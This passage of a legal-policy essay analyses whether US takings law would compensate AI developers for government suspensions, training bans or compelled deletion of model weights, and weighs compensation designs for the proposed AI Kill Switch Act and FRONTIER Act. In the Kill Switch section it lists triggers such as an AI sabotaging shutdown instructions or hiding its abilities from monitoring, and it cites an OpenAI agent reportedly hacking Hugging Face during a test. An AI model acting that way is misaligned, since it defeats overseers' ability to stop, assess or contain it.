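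The June order probably belongs in the second row. Sending licensing letters to individual companies is part of the Commerce Department's normal work, and Congress had not clearly forbidden the department to regulate remote access. Anthropic could therefore have sought compensation even though it doubted the department's authority. It is harder to say whether Anthropic could have proved a taking.

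A federal statute also stops the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a case if the claimant already has a suit pending in another court over the same facts. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this applies even when the two suits ask for different things. A firm that first sues in district court to reopen its business may therefore have to finish that case before it can ask for compensation, and it must still meet the Tucker Act's six-year deadline.

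### Could payment excuse a punitive order?

The Supreme Court said in *Lingle* (2005) that the Takings Clause requires payment for interference that is otherwise proper. If an order serves no public use, or is so arbitrary that it violates due process, then "no amount of compensation can authorize such action". So if a president closed a critic's $12 billion product out of spite, paying the shareholders the full $12 billion would not make the order lawful.

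The Court was right, because a punitive order harms people other than the shareholders. Customers lose a product, and taxpayers pay for the president's revenge. Many founders would rather keep a product than be paid for it. Other companies learn that they can lose their business for voicing criticism. Compensation may reassure investors, but it does much less to reassure people who want to speak freely.

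A reliable guarantee of payment would still weaken threats of this kind, as Bell and Parchomovsky's argument about corruption implies, but it would not justify carrying them out. The public-use requirement adds little protection, because courts accept almost any plausible public purpose and an official who wants to punish an AI company can always cite safety. The ban on retaliation is a better safeguard because it concerns the official's real motive.

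More often, the injustice is that an order is unlawful but the firm gets no compensation. A company that has lost sales has no wages to claim, unlike the three employees in *Lovett*, who had kept working after Congress stopped their pay and could collect their wages once the Supreme Court struck down the law.

The Supreme Court held in *First English* that government must pay for the temporary effects of a valid order that amounts to a taking, and it is hard to see why it should pay less for an invalid one. The dissenting judge in the eviction case thought that officials who exceed their powers should not be able to commit public money that Congress never agreed to spend. This is a serious concern about who controls the budget, but denying compensation leaves the firm to bear the loss from the officials' mistake, even though it had even less control over them than Congress did.

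## Would an AI developer win compensation for a pause or shutdown?

No court has decided whether an order against an AI model is a taking, so the predictions here are inferred from cases about land, mines, pesticides, cigarettes and car dealers. Those cases suggest that a developer would get nothing for a short pause but would have a serious claim if the government made it delete a model. The outcome depends mostly on which property the order destroys.

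### What an AI developer owns

A developer's data centres and chips are ordinary property. A developer ordered to stop offering a model keeps both, and can use the chips to run older models, rent them out or sell them. A claim based on hardware is therefore almost always for a partial loss.

The total wipeout rule may matter more here than the *Lucas* opinion suggests. In *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit noted that other appeals courts apply the rule only to land, but that it had applied the rule to chickens and barges. It left open whether the rule covers intangible property such as contracts. The Federal Circuit hears appeals in most claims against the United States, so a developer could try to use the rule. But the developer would have to show that its property was worthless, which is rarely true of chips.

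The same opinion confirms that valid contracts are property. Even so, in 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had a contract to buy steel, after the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the war. The order was directed at the steelmaker, and the buyer's loss was only a consequence of it. A developer's customer, such as a software company that had built its product on a suspended model, would probably lose for the same reason. The developer's own contracts add little to its claim, because the model's value already includes the income from them.

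Compensation for lost goodwill would be no easier to win. The government had to pay for the customers a laundry lost during the Second World War because it had taken over the laundry, but a suspended developer would still be running its own business.

In June 2026 developers needed no general federal licence to release an AI model, so they were better placed to claim compensation than the owners of the *Atlantic Star*, whose fishing permits the government could revoke. If Congress introduced revocable licences for AI models, developers would lose much of that advantage.

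The most valuable property is usually the model's weights. Trade secret law is the only form of intellectual property law that protects them, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026). Copyright requires a human author, but weights are produced by a mathematical process. Patents cover only specific inventions, and the Federal Circuit held in 2006 that a patent owner has no constitutional claim when the government infringes the patent. A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The owner loses the trade secret once the information becomes public, so a developer that lets anyone download its weights has no trade secret in them for the government to take.

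### A pesticide maker's test data

The Supreme Court has considered a taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use much of this data when reviewing rivals' applications, and disclose much of it to the public.

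The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. It noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, as they could a house. Whether the EPA had to pay Monsanto depended almost entirely on when the company had submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said | Could disclosure be a taking? |
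|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about the agency's use of the data | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The agency must keep trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency may use and disclose the data | No |

In the first period, Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation. In the third, it knew the terms and submitted its data anyway. It had an explicit guarantee only in the middle period, and the Court considered this enough to create a reasonable expectation.

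The Court also refused to count the data's remaining usefulness to Monsanto, such as for registering products abroad, because the value of a trade secret lies in keeping competitors out. That approach would greatly help an AI developer, but it is hard to reconcile with the Grand Central Terminal case, where the station's remaining value counted heavily against its owner.

But *Monsanto* concerned the disclosure of trade secrets, and a developer under a suspension order keeps its weights without having to disclose them to rivals. A pause therefore doesn't affect the developer's right to keep its trade secrets from others, which is the property right that the law protects most clearly.

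### Cigarette recipes

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes and sued before the state published any of the lists.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled 2–1 for the companies. Judge Torruella applied the Penn Central test and found a taking. Judge Selya also found a taking, but thought the test was unnecessary because publishing a trade secret destroys its entire value. Judge Lipez dissented from the result but agreed with Torruella that the Penn Central test applied, so a majority of the judges supported using it.

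Torruella's discussion of the companies' expectations is the most useful part for AI developers. Governments had regulated tobacco heavily for years, but none had published complete recipes by brand. Texas collected similar lists and kept the trade secrets in them confidential. So the companies could reasonably expect their recipes to stay secret even though they expected more regulation. Massachusetts also argued that disclosure was a condition of doing business there. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, the court answered that the state could not require companies to give up trade secrets in order to sell a legal product.

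The companies won an injunction rather than money (Holland & Knight, 2004). Injunctions are unusual in takings cases, and one would be harder to get against the federal government. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court lifted an injunction because the company could sue for compensation afterwards.

### xAI's claim against California

The AI developer xAI has tried to extend these cases to training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation.

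On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The judge accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had described what AI companies do in general, without showing that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. It had also published a summary the day after it sued, which it said revealed no secrets.

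xAI appealed. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November.

Hattingh (2026) had predicted the difficulty in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A developer can state that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. Hattingh knew of no successful claim that disclosing a trade secret is automatically a taking. Only Selya, one of three judges, would have accepted such a claim.

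A shut-down developer would have less trouble with the point on which xAI lost, because a model's weights are a specific set of files that the developer guards closely. The developer would still have to show that the order took the weights.

### What a developer should have expected

Several leading AI developers have warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some have asked for regulation. Government lawyers would quote these statements against a claim for compensation. The Dutch appeal court that rejected Uniper's claim over its coal plant counted the company's own sustainability report against it.

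The American test is objective, however. A court asks what a reasonable company in the claimant's position should have anticipated, as the Federal Circuit repeated in *A & D*. A developer's public warnings therefore matter mainly as evidence of what the whole industry knew. A rival that kept quiet, or called the warnings exaggerated, should do no better than the developer that gave them. If courts penalised firms for giving warnings, developers would have a financial reason to hide dangers that safety regulators need to know about.

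Expecting some regulation is also different from expecting a particular order. The tobacco companies expected health rules but not the publication of their recipes. A developer that asked Congress for mandatory safety tests could reasonably expect to delay a release until its model passed. It had much less reason to expect a letter that took effect the same evening, or an order to erase a model that had passed every test.

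AI's short history of regulation helps both sides. Monsanto's claim to secrecy before 1972 failed partly because pesticides had long been regulated, which is not true of AI. But Hattingh argued that when rules for an industry are only beginning to appear, firms can't reasonably assume that no more will follow. The executive order that Trump signed ten days before the June letter said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, which may have reassured developers. But it did not promise to keep officials from interfering with their models, and courts have rarely protected owners who relied on anything less than a promise.

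### An 18-day suspension

Suppose a developer releases a model that would earn $7 billion in profit in its first year, $4 billion in its second and $1 billion in its third, before newer models make it worthless. Ignoring interest, the model is worth $12 billion. The government suspends only this model on the day of its release, while rivals keep improving theirs. The developer loses the model's most profitable months.

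| Length of the suspension | Profit lost | Share of the model's value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $0.35 billion | 3% |
| 90 days | $1.7 billion | 14% |
| 1 year | $7 billion | 58% |
| 18 months | $9 billion | 75% |
| 2 years | $11 billion | 92% |

An 18-day suspension, like the one Anthropic faced in June 2026, would almost certainly not be a taking. The developer loses every sale during those 18 days, but after *Tahoe-Sierra* a court won't treat the period of a freeze as a separate piece of property. A loss of 3% is far below any that courts have compensated under the *Penn Central* test, and the percentage is smaller if the court measures the loss against the whole firm.

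The developer would also have to show what its property would have been worth if the government had not acted, as *A & D* requires. The opinion cites a landowner that proved it had lost profits when officials refused a permit, but lost its case because it had not shown how far the market value of its 62 acres had fallen. Records of missed sales may therefore not be enough. And if the developer would have withdrawn the model for a week anyway to repair its safeguards, losses from that week would not count.

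Being singled out would strengthen the developer's argument about the character of the government's action, especially if rivals were selling something equally dangerous. The claim would still fail because the developer's loss would be so small.

### A renewable 90-day order

A claim over a single 90-day order would probably fail too, because the order costs the developer only 14% of the model's value. The claim gets stronger each time officials renew the order. The fifth order takes the suspension past a year, the point at which the Supreme Court thought a freeze might deserve "special skepticism".

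The developer's best argument is that a model doesn't keep its value as land does. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the Supreme Court reasoned that land recovers its value once a freeze is lifted. A model suspended for two years has only $1 billion left to earn when the order ends, so the temporary order has destroyed nearly all of the model's value. A court that understood this might treat a long suspension more like a permanent ban.

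The cases have not considered that an order against one developer, besides looking less fair, causes a larger loss than the same order against every developer. If all of them had to stop, no rival would overtake the suspended model, and much of the $12 billion might be delayed instead of lost. A developer that was singled out could use evidence of this larger loss under the economic impact factor, which courts take more seriously than complaints about unequal treatment.

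The main obstacle is still which property the court measures the loss against. If it considers the model alone, an 18-month suspension destroys 75% of the model's value, and some owners have lost at least that much without compensation. If it considers the whole firm, and the firm is worth $100 billion, the same suspension costs 9% of the firm's value. For Anthropic, at its $965 billion valuation, losing a $12 billion model completely would have cost little more than 1%. A start-up with one model has a much stronger claim, but it is less likely to have built anything the government wants to suspend.

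Officials can also make an order they renew four times look like caution, rather than an unannounced ban, by presenting fresh evidence each time instead of sending the same letter.

### An indefinite ban on training larger models

This ban lasts the longest but takes the least from what a developer already has. The developer can still sell its existing models and improve them in other ways, much as Penn Central could still run its station. The developer loses the chance to build something new, but courts seldom treat profits from a product that does not yet exist as property.

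The claim would therefore centre on hardware. Suppose the developer paid $10 billion for a data centre designed for very large training runs. If it can rent the chips to others for running existing models, the site might still be worth $7 billion, a loss of 30%. If every developer has to stop at once, they may all try to rent out or sell their chips, and the value might fall to $4 billion, a loss of 60%. A ban on one developer lowers the value less, because its rivals will buy the chips. So singling out one developer increases its loss on a finished model but reduces its loss on hardware.

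A general ban would also look like the kind of programme that *Penn Central* protects, because it would adjust burdens across an industry for the public's benefit. Developers that had publicly described larger models as the main source of danger would find it hard to argue that the ban was a surprise. The owners of the Barnwell reprocessing plant lost on similar grounds, even though officials had encouraged the project for years.

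A developer in the middle of a training run has a better case. If it has spent $2 billion on a run that needs another $1 billion, the half-trained model may be worth very little. The developer would be claiming money it had already spent on something lawful, rather than profits it hoped to make. Germany compensated power companies for some wasted spending like this, but only where they had relied on an enacted law. An American court would consider the spending under the Penn Central test, and might well decide that $2 billion was a small part of the firm's value.

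### Compelled deletion of weights

An order to delete a model's weights is the closest of the four to an ordinary taking. In *Monsanto*, the Court repeated an earlier statement that a taking depends on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so the developer need not show that officials wanted the weights for themselves. Deletion destroys the trade secret, and on the reasoning in *Monsanto* it shouldn't matter that the developer still has the chips. The developer also avoids the difficulty in *Tahoe-Sierra*, where the restriction was temporary, because the loss here is permanent, and few developers would have expected such an order.

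The government would reply that it may destroy dangerous property without compensating the owner. The rulings on Virginia's cedars and the Manila oil terminals are good precedents for the government if it can show that the model's weights are themselves dangerous because thieves could copy them in minutes. The rulings are weaker precedents if the weights are secure and the only risk comes from offering the model to the public, since the government could remove that risk by banning public access instead of destroying the weights.

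The loss depends on whether the developer may retrain the model. Suppose retraining costs $1 billion and takes six months, during which the model would have earned $3.5 billion. The loss is $4.5 billion, or about 38% of the model's $12 billion value. If the order also forbids retraining, the developer loses the full value.

A government that wanted to avoid paying could instead order the developer to lock the weights away. Courts would probably treat that as a restriction on use, even if nobody ever unlocked them. Officials could also reverse the order if it was a mistake, so it seems the better choice in most cases. But a government that confiscated the weights and ran the model itself would very likely have to pay. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over, the Supreme Court held that the rule for physical takings covers movable goods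 as well as land.

### Ranking the claims

The table ranks the claims from strongest to weakest. The last column is inference.

| Restriction | What the developer keeps | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled deletion | Chips, staff and perhaps the means to retrain | Proof that the weights are dangerous | A serious chance of payment |
| 90-day order, renewed for well over a year | Weights that lose value quickly | The court may count the whole firm | More likely to lose than win |
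| Ban on training larger models | Existing models and most of the hardware's value | Future products are not property | Very likely to lose |
| 18-day suspension | Nearly everything | The loss is too small | Almost certain to lose |

A written promise could change this ranking more than anything else. If a statute guaranteed that a model which passed official tests could stay on sale for two years, a developer suspended after three months could rely on *Monsanto* and on the cases of the housing owners who had a written right to repay their mortgages. Its claim might then be stronger than a claim for deleted weights. A statute that made every release depend on a revocable licence would weaken the developer's position and might defeat even a claim over a two-year suspension.

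Evidence of danger could also reverse the order of the two strongest claims. If a model had already helped someone attack a hospital, a court would be reluctant to make taxpayers pay for the model's deletion. A developer whose model was suspended for a long time, on suspicions that never proved correct, would then have the better claim. The Ninth Circuit's decision on xAI matters less for these four orders because it concerns disclosure, but a ruling that trade secrets can suffer a total wipeout would help a developer whose weights the government had destroyed.

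### Pauses that a developer agrees to

A developer that pauses at officials' request, without an order, may still want compensation. The best guide to whether it could claim is *A & D Auto Sales*, which arose from the 2009 rescue of the American car industry. The government lent General Motors and Chrysler billions of dollars, and both companies dropped many of their dealers during bankruptcy. The dealers sued the United States, saying that it had made the terminations a condition of the loans.

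The Federal Circuit held that the government can be liable for a taking carried out by someone else if it intended the result and used coercion rather than persuasion. Earlier cases show how hard it is to separate the two. After the Second World War, American officials got the newly liberated Philippines to ban the export of military equipment that a group of buyers had bought as surplus, and this counted as coercion. In another case, Congress offered states grants on condition that they banned cigarette sales to minors, and California passed a law that cost a vending machine company valuable contracts. The court found no coercion there because California had chosen to accept the offer.

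The judges listed several matters to consider:

- whether the government insisted on the terminations
- whether they would have happened anyway
- whether the companies needed the money to survive
- whether the government had helped to create their difficulties
- whether it had targeted the dealers

They let the dealers continue the case but told them to explain what their businesses would have been worth without the rescue, since dealers for a bankrupt manufacturer might have lost everything anyway.

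The dealers lost after a five-week trial, and the appeals court affirmed the judgment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The trial judge found no coercion of Chrysler, as the Federal Circuit recounted in *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (2020). Auto Dealer Today, which put the dealers' claim at about $1 billion, reported that the judge relied partly on testimony from the head of the government's task force and Chrysler's former chief executive, who both said the company accepted the terms willingly.

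Suppose officials ask an AI developer to withhold a model for 60 days and hint that an export order will follow if the developer refuses. The developer is better placed than the car dealers were on some of these points. The government created the threat to the developer, whereas it did not cause the collapse in car sales, and it is plainly targeting this developer's model. But the developer may be able to survive without agreeing, and it may have wanted a delay anyway to fix a flaw.

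The developer's larger problem is that its position is closer to Chrysler's than to the dealers'. The Federal Circuit suggested that GM and Chrysler might be unable to claim compensation because they had signed agreements that set out their rights against the government. A developer that signs an agreement to pause and share its model with official testers could face the same objection. The dealers' theory fits better if officials pressure a cloud company into cutting off the developer's computing, because the government would then be acting against the developer through another company.

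Executives' statements at the time will affect the developer's claim. If the chief executive announces that the company has chosen to pause because safety comes first, the government will cite the statement at trial as evidence that the pause was voluntary. A developer that wants to preserve a claim should ask officials to put their demand in writing. They may refuse or drop the demand, which would also be useful for the developer to know.

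### Taking half of the company

The law would treat a transfer of ownership very differently from any of these restrictions. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) explains that the government would use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful.

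Ilya Somin argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the stock transfer would be a taking, because stock is private property and government must pay for half of a house just as it must pay for all of it. As precedent, Somin cited the case of a landlord whom New York forced to accept a cable box, which took up far less than half of the building. Somin also argued that calling the transfer a tax made no difference, because government could otherwise take anyone's house by calling it a tax payable in land.

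If the government takes half the stock of a firm worth $100 billion, the shareholders lose $50 billion and can probably recover all of it. If it instead bans products that account for half of the firm's value, they lose the same amount but will probably recover nothing, because courts have denied compensation for larger percentage losses. The law thus makes it far cheaper for the government to stop a firm from using its property than to acquire a share of it, as it did with the gold and coal mines.

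Somin is probably right about the plan as Sanders described it. The argument is less certain for a tax payable in cash. Somin accepted that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear, and in *Eastern Enterprises* five Justices thought the Takings Clause did not cover a plain demand for money. Shareholders might have to sell stock to pay such a tax, but the government would not gain votes on the board.

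Sanders justified the plan by arguing that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art and code, mostly without permission or payment. This resembles the argument that owners should receive less when the public helped create the value of their property. Somin replied that almost every product depends on earlier knowledge, and that writers whose work a company copied unlawfully should sue it for damages. The second reply is better, because giving stock to the government would not pay the writers. Somin accepted that government may restrict dangerous uses of AI, and neither of his replies is an objection to safety rules.

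President Trump has preferred to negotiate. His administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025 and has discussed a "partnership" with AI developers. Huddleston and DeHaven doubted that such deals could be voluntary in the ordinary sense when the government also controls the companies' federal contracts, antitrust cases and permits. Somin thought the approach legally doubtful but less obviously unconstitutional than the Sanders plan. A developer that gave up a 10% stake to get a suspended model back on sale could at least point to specific property that the government now held. But because it had signed the deal, it would have to prove coercion and overcome the objection that the Federal Circuit raised about GM and Chrysler.

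## How could an AI shutdown law provide for payment?

A suspended developer has to rely on general takings law because no statute deals with its loss. Congress could address compensation in the law that authorises the shutdown. On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let officials stop an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention compensation, and neither does the part of the FRONTIER Act that covers emergency orders.

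### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Very few companies meet both thresholds, which the Secretary could revise every year. Read literally, the revenue threshold would exclude a new model such as Fable 5, which was three days old when the Commerce Secretary's letter arrived.

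The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from monitoring, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The definition also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could include fairly minor misbehaviour.

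Incidents during structured testing do not count under the AI kill switch bill. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) noted that the bill might not have covered this breach, because it began inside the test and involved an unreleased model.

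The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but it could go as far as a complete shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

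The bill sets no expiration date for an order, so an order could easily become a mandated shutdown. The bill does require the developer to preserve the model's weights. This protects the developer from the most serious loss, but it also removes what would have been the developer's strongest takings claim.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The orders could restrict training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property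 damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions that would end it.

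The developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic had no such right in June 2026. However, the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses runs the hearing.

A federal district court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. No court can review a provisional order before a final one is issued, except to decide whether the Act is constitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge may never consider whether the evidence justified it. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

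The Act sets a general computing threshold, but each order must name a developer. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer might quote this as evidence that the bill singles out firms by description, although the threshold makes it look more like ordinary regulation.

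Neither bill has become law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one cosponsor pushed for a committee vote in September. On 19 November, Democrat Lori Trahan, another sponsor, described changes to how the bill treats state laws, but she had not published new text by the end of the month. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, and that would be a good time to add terms on payment.

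### What silence means for a developer

A statute that leaves out compensation does not cancel the constitutional right to it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court did not treat Congress's silence as withdrawing the right to sue under the Tucker Act. A developer could therefore still claim a taking under either bill, though a claim over a suspension of a few months would probably fail.

The FRONTIER Act could make some compensation claims harder. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes emergency orders as the "exclusive means" by which federal officials may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed the Act would be unenforceable, and the developer could seek an injunction or a declaration that it was unlawful. But because Congress would have clearly forbidden the order, the Federal Circuit's reasoning in the eviction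 case would probably defeat a claim for compensation. In that case, a developer that obeyed an illegal letter for 18 days would get nothing for those days. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to the Act that lets developers recover specified losses from orders issued outside it.

### Three prices for the same 90 days

A promise to compensate a developer means little unless the law specifies which loss it covers. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1 trillion in total, and the government then suspends its main model for 90 days. The figures below are hypothetical.

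| What the law measures | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Idle computing | $8 million a day for 90 days | $720 million |
| Lost profit | $20 million a day for 90 days | $1.8 billion |
| Fall in share value | 5% of $1 trillion | $50 billion |

The largest figure is about 69 times the smallest. The loss from idle computing is the easiest to prove, because the developer has invoices and records of chip use. It is also the easiest to reduce. If the developer can rent out half the capacity at cost, the loss falls to $360 million.

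Lost profit is closer to what the order costs the developer, but it requires estimating how many customers would have stayed and what they would have paid. Lost profit and computing costs can also overlap. If the $20 million is profit after paying for computing, the developer loses $20 million a day and still pays $8 million a day for chips it can't use, so its full loss is $28 million a day, or $2.52 billion over 90 days. If the $20 million is profit before computing costs, adding the $8 million would count it twice.

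The fall in share value is the worst basis for payment. It reflects investors' guesses about later orders and whether the model is dangerous. Shares may also recover when the order ends, after some shareholders have sold. The FRONTIER Act excludes lost share value from "property" when it measures the damage a model might do, so using a more generous measure for the developer's own loss would be odd.

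On these figures, the fines alone would also give a developer little financial reason to comply. A developer that defied an order and kept earning $20 million a day would roughly break even under the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine and would keep $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act's. Compliance would depend mostly on court orders and, under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of prison.

### Seven ways to write the clause

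Congress has several choices between paying nothing and paying for everything. The table applies them to the 90-day order, on the assumption that full market value is close to the lost profit of $1.8 billion.

| Design | Cost to taxpayers | Effect on the developer | Effect on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, with advance notice | $0 | Strong reason for caution | Little financial restraint |
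| Full market value | About $1.8 billion | Weak reason for caution | Strong restraint if the agency pays |
| Unrecoverable investment only | Up to $720 million | Some reason to overbuild | Moderate restraint if the agency pays |
| Payment only if the order was unfounded | $0 or about $1.8 billion | Caution about real dangers | Reason to check the evidence first |
| Arbitration | Whatever arbitrators award, less any share that rivals pay | Depends on the measure | Depends on who pays |
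| Industry-funded insurance | $0 | Caution if premiums reflect risk | Little financial restraint |
| A licence allowing 45 unpaid days, then idle computing costs | $360 million | A known risk to plan for | Reason to finish within 45 days |

**Notice** costs little, but it works only when the public can safely wait, as with the Dutch coal plants. In an emergency, a chance to fix the problem is more useful. If the developer can repair its safeguards in a week and resume sales, it loses $140 million in profit instead of $1.8 billion.

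**Full market value** compensates the developer most completely. But it creates the most moral hazard and is the hardest to calculate, because nobody rents out a leading model for 90 days.

A shutdown law could pay a developer only for investment it can't recover, much as part of Germany's nuclear settlement covered wasted spending. The law should subtract whatever the developer could have earned by renting out its chips, whether or not it tried, because otherwise it would have no reason to look for tenants. The law should also exclude anything the developer spent after officials warned it about the danger. This would be roughly fair, since taxpayers would cover the money the order wasted and shareholders would bear the loss of the profits they had hoped for.

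A law could pay developers only when a shutdown order was unfounded. The law should define "unfounded" by whether the evidence justified the order when officials issued it and each time they renewed it. Judging the order in hindsight seems fairest at first, because the developer of a dangerous model would get nothing and the developer of a harmless one would be paid in full, but it would make government pay for nearly all sensible precautions against unlikely catastrophes.

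In private disputes, American courts similarly require someone who obtains a temporary injunction to put up security, which normally must cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful. The federal government is exempt. Congress could remove the exemption for AI orders, but someone independent would have to decide the claim, because under the FRONTIER Act's hearing procedure the Secretary would rule on whether the Secretary's own department owed $1.8 billion. The law should also stop developers from using the withdrawal of an order as proof of a mistake. Otherwise, officials may keep a pointless order in force to avoid admitting one.

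**Arbitration** has a precedent in the pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*. A company that relied on a rival's earlier test data had to offer to pay that rival, and an arbitrator set the price if the two could not agree. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to arbitrate before suing the government for any shortfall, and the following year it upheld the use of binding arbitration. Arbitrators who understand the industry could probably value a suspended model faster than a court could.

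The pesticide law also made the company that benefited pay, much like the charge on beneficiaries that Bell and Parchomovsky favour. But the pesticide makers had chosen to use Monsanto's data, while rivals of a suspended developer may have done nothing more than accept the customers it lost. Charging the rivals is harder to justify unless they lobbied for the order.

**Industry-funded insurance** would cost taxpayers nothing. Suppose four developers each face a 5% chance a year of an order costing $1.8 billion. A fair premium would be $90 million a year each, or $360 million in total, so one order would use up five years of premiums. An order before that much had built up would bankrupt the pool unless its members agreed to pay more afterwards. American nuclear operators have an arrangement of this kind for compensating accident victims. Developers in a pool would have a good reason to check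 one another's safety, but they would also be paying to keep a competitor in business, and it is unclear why they should pay when officials have made a mistake.

A **licence** could set the terms in advance. For example, it could let officials suspend a model for 45 days without payment and require them to pay for idle computing after that. Investors could then plan for the risk. A 10% chance each year of losing $900 million in profit over those 45 days costs $90 million a year on average. Michelman's warning about licences applies here, because investors would learn almost nothing from a vague statement that officials may suspend any model at any time.

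The law also limits what a licence can make a developer give up. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that growers had to hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. A licence that let government confiscate a model's weights without payment might fail for the same reason, though one that allowed a short suspension would be much safer.

Of these designs, a stated unpaid period followed by payment for unrecoverable costs seems the most workable. No one has to be found at fault, and both the developer and the government can estimate the payment while the order is in force. This design would still undercompensate a developer that built a valuable model cheaply, so there is a case for also paying lost profit when an independent body finds that the evidence did not justify the order.

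### Charging the agency without paying the firm

All of these designs treat payment as a single transaction, but Michael Heller and James Krier's *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings* (1999) shows that it serves two purposes, which the law can pursue separately. Making the government pay gives officials a reason to consider the cost of their decisions, and giving the money to the owner spreads the loss more fairly.

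| | The developer receives money | The developer receives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency pays** | Ordinary compensation from its budget | The agency pays into a public fund |
| **The agency doesn't pay** | A central fund or industry pool pays | Ordinary regulation |

If the Commerce Department had to move $720 million from its budget into an AI safety research fund whenever it suspended the model for 90 days, officials would have a reason to keep the order short. The developer would receive nothing, so it would have no extra reason to build a risky model or an oversized data centre. This would avoid the usual conflict between restraining the government and discouraging carelessness by developers.

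Having the agency pay into a fund has two weaknesses. Congress can refill the department's budget, which would turn the charge into a transfer between public accounts that nobody notices. The developer is also no better off, so its complaint that it bore a loss for everyone else's safety remains. If a court found that the order was a taking, the Constitution would require payment to the owner, however much the agency had paid into the fund.

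The opposite arrangement suits a case where both the officials and the developer acted reasonably. A central fund could pay the developer without drawing on the agency's budget. That would be fairer to the developer but would not make officials more careful.

### Would officials hesitate in an emergency?

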